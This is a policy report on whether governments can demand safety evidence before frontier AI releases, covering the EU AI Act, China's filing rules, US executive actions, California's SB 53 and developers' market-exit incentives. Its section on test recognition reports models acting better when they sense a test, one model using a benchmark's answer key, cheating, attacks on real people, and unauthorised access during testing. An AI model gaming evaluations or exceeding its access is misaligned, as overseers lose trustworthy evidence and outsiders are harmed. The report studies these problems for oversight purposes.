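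New models also arrive quickly. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay opposing approval, says that a typical drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, while AI models "often come and go in just 10-15 months". The comparison is a little unfair, because most of a drug's development time goes on research and trials. But even the FDA's ten-month review target would be too slow for AI. In June 2026 the US government suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and by 11 November Anthropic had released Fable 5.2.

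Research findings can become outdated even faster. A researcher who posts as peralice had reported that AI models often keep cheating on tasks even when they are obviously being tested. Four days later, a new model behaved differently, as peralice (2026) describes in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*.

A review lasting weeks would be more realistic if the reviewers already knew the model. The FDA advises companies on their studies long before they apply, and the Ada Lovelace Institute proposes that AI developers notify regulators before large training runs and keep them informed throughout. Reviewers could then spend the final weeks on what had changed. But they would need access to models that the developer might never sell, which goes well beyond a rule about sales.

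### Models that recognise a test

A pill has the same chemistry in a trial as in a pharmacy, but an AI model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use if it can distinguish the two. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They asked the models to distinguish 413 transcripts of tests from 333 transcripts of real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models did better than their predecessors. The study did not measure how often models consider unprompted whether they are being tested, or how often they act on the answer.

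Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported a research lab's finding that Chinese models' evaluation awareness had risen within months from almost none to nearly the level of US models.

In some cases, recognising a test has clearly spoiled the result. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that it was taking BrowseComp, a test of web research, then found the answer key and used it. Anthropic has also looked for signs of recognition in models' internal activity, and found them in about 26% of the problems in one coding test and 16% of a test involving destructive actions, but in under 1% of real conversations. Models state such suspicions less often, so an assessor who reads only their written reasoning will miss some cases.

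Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example of how a model's ability to recognise tests could mislead a regulator. A model that schemes against its users in 5% of tests would pass a safety limit of 10%. But if recognising the tests lowers the rate by 20 percentage points, the model will scheme in 25% of real cases. Repeating the tests would not reveal the problem. Reporting one average across test-like and realistic cases would not reveal it either, because a model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other can have the same average as a model that misbehaves half the time in both. The assessor has to measure the two settings separately.

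The evidence on how much models change their behaviour when tested is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in OpenAI's safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests, so the tests understated their safety. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a substantial effect, the direction of which depended on whether the stated purpose was correct. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites separate research in which models' own remarks about being in a test had little effect on what they did.

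Other findings are more worrying. In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that Vishwarupe and colleagues discuss, a model acted covertly more often when researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation, and less often when they added reasoning about being in a test. When peralice put Fable 5.2 in an environment where it could cheat, it cheated 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time after peralice added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work with a single environment, and peralice calls it tentative, but it suggests that reassuring results from older models may not apply to newer ones.

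A model may also behave badly because it believes nothing in a test is real. During a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model seems to think it is in a simulation. Otherwise a developer could dismiss almost any bad result by pointing to the model's reasoning.

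*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results were unreliable. An approval law would have to specify what happens in such a case. If the developer has the burden of proof, the model stays off the market even though no one has found anything wrong with it.

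Tests of AI models are better at revealing danger than at proving safety, which is awkward for a system that asks developers to prove safety. If a model does something dangerous in a test, the assessor knows that it can, but good behaviour or failure at a dangerous task is weaker evidence, because the model might have recognised the test or underperformed deliberately. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of evaluation awareness was measured.

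Developers hold evidence that could reduce the uncertainty. They can compare a model's behavior in tests with its behavior in real use, as OpenAI did, while outsiders usually have no usage records. Access to a model's internal activity would also help. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved in tests as it did with real users. Evaluation awareness therefore makes test scores less useful to a regulator, but strengthens the case for also requiring usage records and access to the model.

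### The cost of delay

The idea of approving AI models like drugs gained attention in Washington when Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the Trump administration was considering it. He spoke of releasing advanced models only once they were "proven safe". The White House chief of staff then played down the remark, and *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argued against the idea.

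The essay starts with beta blockers, a group of heart drugs. The FDA approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, but not for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that delays to beta blockers led to thousands of deaths each year. Officials have reason to be too cautious because the public blames them for approving a drug that turns out to be harmful, but rarely for deaths that an unapproved drug might have prevented.

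The essay argues that delay could do more harm with AI than with drugs. A drug treats particular conditions, while one AI model can help people read scans, find security flaws, detect fraud and develop medicines. Holding back the model delays all of these uses, including the great majority that are harmless. Requiring approval would also favour large companies, which can afford compliance staff and survive a postponed launch.

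This is a strong objection to a single gate for general-purpose models, though it overstates the loss. Older models would normally stay on sale during a review, so the public would lose only the new model's improvements, and only until the review ended. That loss could still be large if, for example, the new model could find security flaws that the older ones missed. The Ada Lovelace Institute shares the concern about large companies. It notes that clinical trials can cost tens of millions of dollars, and suggests lighter requirements for small AI companies with few users.

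Requiring developers to file evidence without waiting for approval could avoid most of the delay. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes starting with lighter approval requirements and stronger transparency rules, then making approval stricter as standards improve. But without an approval requirement, a developer that knows it can release has less reason to do extra tests. A law could prescribe the tests that a filing must contain, but the assessor would still need a way to stop a release if the results were alarming.

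Another option is to release a model in stages. A developer could start with vetted researchers, or with a small trial in real conditions under a regulator's supervision. The FDA similarly allows human trials of gene editing only in limited cases. Early access could also go to the people who would benefit most, and even the essay against approval calls it reasonable to give cybersecurity defenders a head start. But rare problems may not appear until many more people use the model.

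A deadline for the review would limit the delay, but much depends on what happens if the assessor misses it. Under American drug law, companies could once sell a drug by default when time ran out, but since 1962 they have had to wait for a decision. The AI Now Institute notes that companies paying the FDA's fees receive regular reports on whether it has met its review deadlines, so a deadline can also add to their influence over the agency. For AI, automatic permission after a few weeks would keep delays short, but if the assessor had too few staff, developers could get their models onto the market by waiting.

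## Which governments already tie AI releases to evidence?

China comes closest to regulating AI like a new drug. Before a company opens a generative AI service to the Chinese public, it normally has to file test results and get officials to accept them. The European Union lets developers release a model without waiting for approval, but the European Commission can demand evidence about it and, if necessary, take it off the market. The US government describes its review as voluntary, but in June 2026 one developer withdrew two models after a government order, and another limited a launch at the government's request. California requires documents from large developers but does not review their models.

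### The steps in the EU AI Act

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk (a risk of large-scale harm) if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount, or of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore find out about a large model before training ends.

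Developers can release a model without the Commission's permission, but the Act gives the Commission several powers, most of which it needs a reason to use.

Article 53 requires developers to keep up-to-date technical documentation covering the model's architecture and size, the main design choices, where the training data came from and how the developer selected it, and how much computing power and energy the training used. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must also contain evaluation results and describe any red-teaming. Developers hand it over only when the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) or a national authority asks for it. They must also give information about the model to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-weight models are exempt from some of these requirements.

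Article 55 also requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The risks include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Developers must report incidents without being asked, which matters because officials cannot ask about an incident they have not heard of.

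Next, under the European Commission's text of *Article 91*, the Commission may request the documentation or any other information it needs to judge whether a developer is complying. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The AI Office can discuss the matter with the developer beforehand. The Commission may also request non-public information for the Act's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, if the panel needs it for its work and can justify the request.

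The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the AI Office examine a developer's model directly when the information already gathered does not settle whether the developer is complying, or when the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the board that represents the member states, and it can use outside experts to do the testing.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) sets out what "access" means. Access can include the source code, the model's weights and the computers that run it, and evaluators can be allowed to inspect and change the model's internal state while it is working. It can extend to everything the developer's own employees can see. The developer may not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can require it to turn off any logging of what the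 testers do. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model to answer them, so turning off logging also protects future tests.

On paper, the AI Office's access goes further than drug regulators' access to data. An FDA reviewer receives records of the company's trials, while the AI Office could run its own experiments on the product with the company's tools. But the FDA gets records for every new drug, whereas the AI Office must first decide to investigate.

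If the European Commission is not satisfied, *Article 93* allows it to request that the developer comply, reduce a risk that an evaluation has shown to be serious, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can avoid further action by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding.

The implementing regulation lets the Commission block a model from the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the Act. This is the closest EU law comes to a veto before release, but the Commission has to show an apparent infringement, whereas under American drug law the company has to show that its product is safe and works.

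The Commission can fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. Under Article 101, it can impose a fine for any one of several failures, including refusing to answer, giving a misleading answer, refusing access to the model, or failing to carry out a requested measure. A developer that has otherwise obeyed the Act can therefore be fined for withholding evidence. Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

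Developers get some protection in return. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges officials to keep trade secrets and source code confidential, request only the data they strictly need and store it securely. Outside experts make the same commitment. When choosing them, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, and the developer can object that an expert is not independent. The Act has no equivalent of the data exclusivity period that drug companies receive, but one is less necessary because AI developers are not asking the regulator to stop rivals from relying on their test results.

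### What a model report contains

The Act describes the duties for models with systemic risk in only a few lines. The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives the details. Developers that don't sign the Code must show in another way that they comply with the Act.

Its safety and security chapter calls for two main documents. The first, a framework, explains how the company manages severe risks across all its models and must name who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) divides these responsibilities into oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The second, the model report, is the closest thing in AI to a drug company's dossier, since the developer files one for each model.

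A model report describes the model, how it behaves and how the developer expects people to use it. The developer must also justify the release by explaining why it considers the remaining risks acceptable, how much safety margin remains and what would make the justification fail. The report covers how the developer identified the risks, what tests it ran and which safeguards it put in place. The developer attaches any reports by independent evaluators, or explains why it used none.

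For each relevant test, the developer includes at least five randomly chosen examples of what it asked the model and how the model responded, and the AI Office can request more. The examples let officials see whether the model was unable to do a dangerous task or, for example, refused in a way that a misuser could get round. They are a much smaller sample than the patient-level data that let FDA statisticians redo an entire analysis, so the Office would usually have to accept the developer's overall scores or ask for the full results.

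The report is due by the time the developer places the model on the market. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days if it provides an interim report. The AI Office may therefore still be reading the report when customers start using the model. It receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. Developers must update the report when its reasoning may no longer hold, and at least every six months for their most capable models.

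The Code also sets deadlines for a developer's first report of an incident: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and ten days for a death.

The Commission's first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but none of the leading Chinese developers. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Act also binds companies that did not sign, but the Commission has to work out from scratch whether their methods are good enough.

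A signature also does not prove that a report is accurate. In November 2026, three civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders, arguing that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check claims about evaluation results and computing power itself.

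### What the EU has asked for since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that each was titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler describes the Office's approach before August as very cooperative, but the requests showed that it now expected developers to have their documents ready. Developers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their duties under Article 55.

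Press accounts differ on which companies received which questions. *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), an AFP report in The Star, says the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies, mostly about safety and copyright. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) adds that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while some developers of the most advanced models received separate letters about safety.

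The Commission has not named the recipients, but Euractiv's version is the most detailed and probably the best guide. Virkkunen said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been talking to them closely for months, so a company that got no letter was not necessarily overlooked.

In its safety questions, the Commission asked how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, and how much access they give to external evaluators. It also asked what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders and how they monitor a model's use after release. The copyright letters went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions. Many had provided only brief information about their data, or none, even though the Act already required it.

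If a company does not reply, the Commission can send a second request, and the company then risks a fine for not answering. *The EU can now inspect AI models* (Stan, 2026) also notes that a refusal alone is punishable.

OpenAI soon faced more specific questions about the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic faced questions about incidents it had disclosed, in which its models gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 9 October the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from both companies. Euronews covered the requests five days later in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). According to a summary of that report in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office wrote to the companies because it considered the documents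 they had disclosed voluntarily insufficient.

The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. According to Uuk, the Commission also wanted information on reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Only the developers can answer most of these questions in full. For example, a company's public account of one incident does not show how many others there were.

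*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on 6 December that the Commission was still assessing both companies' replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal investigations to open in December or January, but the Commission would confirm only that it had sent requests. Some legal experts doubt that the Act covers incidents during internal testing. So far, the Commission has used its new powers to obtain answers that developers had not volunteered, but nobody outside the Commission knows how complete those answers are.

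Officials may also struggle to use what they receive. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported that the unit evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff. In May, five members of the European Parliament from different political groups warned that the AI Office had too few resources for its tasks. The Office can bring in outside experts to help with testing, but its own staff still have to decide what to test and what the results mean.

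Before August, the Office and its evaluators also had trouble getting access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos, and the Office could not yet compel developers to provide it. The first contested request under Article 92 will be a better test of the EU's position than the letters, because a developer can answer a questionnaire without letting anyone examine its model.

The summer's incidents also raised doubts about whether officials hear of problems in time. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a corporate blog. But Euractiv reported that OpenAI had notified the EU of the hack under the AI Act. Both accounts could be true if the notification came after the blog post.

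### China's filing before launch

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. Officials interpret this condition broadly enough to cover most public chatbots. A company that develops a model without offering it to the Chinese public does not have to file.

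The company applies through the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. Its file contains a security assessment, the service's terms of use, the rules its staff followed when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The provincial office examines the file and tries out the service, then sends the file to the CAC's national office for further review. A company that only builds an app on a model that has already passed can usually register the app locally, which is quicker.

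A technical standard from February 2024 specifies the tests. It lists 31 risks and requires the company to have at least 2,000 test questions that cover them. The company must then check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, 90% of which have to be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. To limit excessive caution, the standard also allows it to refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions that it should answer.

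The company must also examine its training data. Reviewers check a random sample of at least 4,000 items by hand, and 96% must be free of illegal or harmful content. A national standard that took effect in November 2025 kept most of this approach.

With these thresholds, the Chinese authorities have simply chosen a pass mark. This answers one objection to approving AI like drugs, that nobody has agreed what counts as success. But the 31 risks mainly concern the content of a model's answers, such as subversion, discrimination, infringement of others' rights and commercial misconduct. A model could pass without anyone learning whether it can hack a company's network or evade its developer's control, so the CAC's evidence would be of limited use to an assessor worried about catastrophic risks. Much of the process also serves political censorship.

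China has shown that a government can require a review before launch without stopping companies from releasing new services. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 302 approved filings by the end of 2024 and more than 700 by the end of 2025. These totals do not show how many applicants gave up, how long they waited or how much they weakened their products to pass.

Officials can ask for more information after launch. The Interim Measures require companies to cooperate with inspections and explain the source, scale and type of their training data, their labelling rules and how their algorithms work. Officials must keep commercial secrets confidential. Penalties include warnings and suspension of the service, and the CAC can have foreign services blocked if they break the rules.

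### America's voluntary review

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

Under the order's review, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building meets that threshold. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences before attackers get the model. The 30 days end when these partners gain access, so the public may wait longer.

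The order promises to protect developers' intellectual property and keep the material confidential. It asks for access to the model but does not list any test results, training records or incident logs that a developer must provide. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) predicts that participants will still face questions about architecture, training data and red-teaming. Because the threshold depends on cyber capability, a model that was dangerous mainly because of its biological knowledge might never qualify for review.

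The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps in a voluntary scheme. Major developers could decline to take part, the criteria could be too narrow, and 30 days could be too short to find the risks. Collecting sensitive details of many models in federal systems would also give attackers a target. The order provided no new money, so it was unclear how agencies would pay for some of the work.

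The administration presents the order as support for the industry. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) emphasises innovation, cybersecurity and American leadership. The order criticises "overly burdensome regulation" and rules out using the review to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models.

### Two releases in June

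On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to direct Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Reddy explains in *#163 A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government later let a small group of approved cyber defenders use Mythos again, and eventually lifted the restrictions.

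Sexton notes that the officials who received the warning about Fable 5's safeguards had not taken part in earlier safety evaluations. Sexton considers OpenAI's GPT-5.5 similarly capable, but it faced no such order. The episode shows that a government can close a market quickly, but the directive neither required evidence from Anthropic nor specified a test its models could pass to return to sale.

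On 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but released it only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this bad news because the company had planned an open launch. The government agreed to a general release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI's statements and cites an 8 July Axios report of the government's approval.

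OpenAI cooperated even though it was not under an export control directive and the executive order gave the government no power to delay the launch. It had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier, so the government did not need to repeat the threat.

The administration finished its framework for the voluntary review in early August. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) and said industry representatives would meet at the White House the next day to discuss it, but gave no details of its contents. By mid-October the administration had not published it, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it or whether it restricted sharing models with other governments.

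### Is the voluntary review a licence?

Critics on both the left and the right say the review is mandatory in practice. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls it "voluntary" in name only. In its view, the administration now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public may use a model, all without authority from Congress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval.

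Reddy explains how a voluntary scheme can become compulsory without threats. The NSA's benchmark is classified, so a developer can find out whether its model qualifies only by talking to the government. The government also helps choose the partners who get early access, which makes taking part a commercial advantage. Reddy also considers whether developers might instead ignore the scheme because nothing in it compels them, though that seemed unlikely after June.

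The critics are partly right. The government controlled when two leading developers could sell their most capable models, and it has published no rule that would entitle a developer to release a model. But Anthropic faced a binding order under export control law, while OpenAI agreed to a request, and two cases in one month do not establish how the government will treat every later model. The unpublished framework might also contain clear criteria, in which case the critics' complaint would be about secrecy rather than arbitrary power.

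The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same, but it objects to a president holding this power alone. An administration could, for instance, give an allied political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a competitor of a company the president's family had invested in. The Center wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, but with public disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule them.

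Secrecy also makes the system worse at producing evidence. Drug companies run expensive trials because they know which results the FDA will want. An AI developer that doesn't know the government's criteria has little reason to pay for a particular test, and may do better by staying on good terms with officials. It might show them a lot of evidence informally, but later assessors would have no standard file to compare with other developers' files.

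### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. Under the bill, licensed auditors called independent verification organisations would check AI companies' safety claims and procedures. Sexton notes that the Secretary of Commerce could use the bill's emergency power to suspend or restrict a model even while the developer is still building it.

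Private auditors might keep up with AI companies better than a government agency, and might be harder for a White House to influence. But the companies they audit would pay them, which could make them reluctant to report bad news. Auditors would also find it harder than officials to get classified information. The bill would produce ongoing evidence and allow intervention in an emergency, but Sexton's most important criticism is that it would not require anyone, public or private, to decide before release whether a model should reach the public.

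The bill was still a proposal when Sexton wrote in August. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so its prospects may depend on whether the new majority prefers private auditors or stronger powers for a government agency.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its strictest duties apply to those that also earn more than $500 million a year.

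Besides their risk frameworks, these large developers must publish a report on each new or substantially changed frontier model by the time they make it available. In the report, they must summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

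Developers give California some evidence in confidence. They send the state regular summaries of risk from internal use and must report any critical safety incident to its Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. California's public records law does not apply to these reports, so a developer can describe a failure to the state without revealing it to competitors.

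SB 53 gives California no power to inspect a model or stop its sale. The attorney general can seek fines, including for a false statement about catastrophic risk, and a public court case could reveal much of what the company tried to withhold. The law also protects employees who report dangers, which gives the state a way to learn about evidence a company has left out. A federal law could override SB 53, and a single national standard is one of the main things AI companies want from Congress.

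### The demands compared

| Regime | Evidence demanded | When | Who sees it | Penalty for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Technical documentation, model reports, incident reports, answers to questions and access to the model | Model report by release under the Code, incident reports by set deadlines, the rest on request | The AI Office, its appointed experts and, for some documents, national authorities | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model |
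| China's Interim Measures | Security assessment, test questions, blocked keywords, data-labelling rules and access to the service | Before the public launch, with further inspections later | Provincial and national offices of the CAC | No lawful launch; warnings, suspension or blocking if the service is already running |
| US Executive Order 14409 | Access to models with advanced cyber capabilities; any further requirements are unpublished | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | The NSA and other federal agencies | None in the order, though the government has separately used export controls |
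| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Evidence about the company's safety claims and procedures | During development and after release, with 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk | Licensed private auditors, and the Secretary of Commerce if they report such a risk | The Secretary could suspend or restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk |
| California's SB 53 | A risk framework, a report on each new model, incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use | Model report by release, incidents within 15 days or 24 hours, internal-use summaries normally every three months | The public for the framework and model reports, state officials for the rest | Up to $1 million per violation |

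## Would a developer hand over evidence or leave the market, and does a divided world market change the answer?

A developer that dislikes one of these demands can stop selling in the country that makes it. Whether leaving pays depends on how much the market earns compared with what it costs to comply. The developer gains by complying if

V − D − C − L > 0

V is a year's profit from the market. D is the profit the developer loses because the demand for evidence delays its launch, and C is the cost of preparing the filing. L is the expected loss from disclosing the evidence. Officials might leak it to a competitor, someone might use it in a lawsuit, or the assessor might pass it to another government. An expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% chance of a leak that would cost €6 billion counts as €60 million.

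### A small market and a large one

The numbers in this table are invented. They are in millions of euros, and assume that the demand delays the launch by three months.

| | Small market | Large market |
|---|---|---|
| V: a year's profit | 40 | 2,000 |
| D: loss from delay | 10 | 500 |
| C: cost of the filing | 10 | 10 |
| L: expected loss from leaks, liability or onward sharing | 60 | 60 |
| V − D − C − L | −40 | 1,430 |

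The developer would give up the small market and stay in the large one, because C and L together come to 70 however few customers a country has. Delay takes a quarter of the year's profit in both markets, so it does not explain the difference. C barely changes with market size because a filing takes about as much work for Malta as for Germany. L does not shrink either, because a training method leaked in Malta is as useful to a competitor as one leaked in Germany, and the leak hurts the developer's sales everywhere.

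With these numbers, the developer breaks even when three quarters of V equals 70, or when the market earns it about €93 million a year. Even if a country removed the review delay entirely, the break-even point would only fall to €70 million. Cutting L from 60 to 10 lowers it to about €27 million, which makes the small market worth keeping by a margin of €10 million. A small country therefore has most to gain from secure storage, a good record of keeping secrets, and modest requests, since a summary of test results carries a much smaller L than a copy of the model.

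V also depends on what the developer would withhold. If it withholds a new model but keeps selling its older ones, it loses only the extra profit from the new one. If that model would add 80 in the large market, the sum is 80 − 20 − 10 − 60 = −10, so the developer holds it back. A developer is therefore much more likely to delay a single model than to leave the market entirely.

Revenue in this industry is growing so fast that V can overtake L in a country within a year. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile by a market research firm, estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $80 billion at the end of October 2026. Sales in a country that supplied 1% of that revenue would have risen from $90 million a year to $800 million. If a fifth of that were profit, V would have risen from $18 million to $160 million. L has probably risen too, since the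 company's secrets are now worth more to its competitors, but is unlikely to have risen ninefold.

Motives other than profit can affect whether a developer discloses evidence or leaves a market. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. A developer might also comply at a loss in one country to stay on good terms with officials in others, or refuse to comply in a profitable country because it expects other governments to copy the demand.

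### Does the Brussels effect apply to evidence?

Companies often follow EU rules outside the EU because making one product for the whole world is cheaper than making two. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the "Brussels effect" in 2012 and gave five conditions for it. The jurisdiction needs a large market, the capacity to enforce its rules and the will to make them stricter than other countries' rules. The rules must also apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, rather than something that can, such as investors' money. Finally, making a separate version for other markets must be impractical or expensive.

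Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, applied these ideas to the AI Act when it was still a proposal. They separate two decisions: whether a company stays in the EU and, if it does, whether it sells the compliant product elsewhere too. The absolute size of the EU market matters most for the first decision, while its size relative to other markets matters for the second. They cite an estimate that the EU and the United States together account for more than half of the world's spending on AI.

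Staying is also more attractive if demand is inelastic, so that customers keep buying when compliance makes a product more expensive or slightly worse. Siegmann and Anderljung think European consumers would have few alternatives, because the rules also cover imports. They are less sure how suppliers would respond. Companies and investors might invest in other markets first and enter the EU later, and small companies would find the fixed costs of compliance harder to bear than large ones.

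The second decision depends largely on how early in development the two versions would have to diverge. If compliance means changing the training data, the developer has to train and maintain two models, which is expensive. If it only means adding a notice for European users, a second version costs almost nothing. Siegmann and Anderljung tentatively expected the Act to influence products abroad in areas such as risk management, record-keeping, transparency and cybersecurity. They also thought a market dominated by a few large companies would make this more likely, since a company loses less by complying everywhere if its main competitors do the same.

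Evidence meets the last of Bradford's conditions only in part. If a test that the EU requires reveals a fault, the developer will probably fix it in the model it sells to everyone, so customers in Brazil benefit too. But the developer can send the test report to a European regulator without sharing it with the Brazilian government, at no extra cost.

A second regulator therefore has to make its own demand, although the first has made that demand easier to meet. C falls to almost nothing once the file exists, and the developer can no longer argue that it has no such results. L does not fall in the same way, because each new recipient could leak the file. In the invented small market, cutting C from 10 to 1 only improves the result from −40 to −31. Published documents are different because anyone in the world can read a summary once a developer has posted it for Europeans.

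### What developers have done so far

Developers have usually held back particular products for a time while continuing to sell others. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, examined 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that 11% of them reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, while the figure for the UK was 7%. Delays became less common over time, and in the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market.

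The study tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases it found to regulation, with data protection law the main obstacle. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any of them. But the Commission could not enforce the Act's duties for general-purpose models until two months after the study period ended, and according to Figueiredo (2026), the researchers caution that enforcement could create barriers later.

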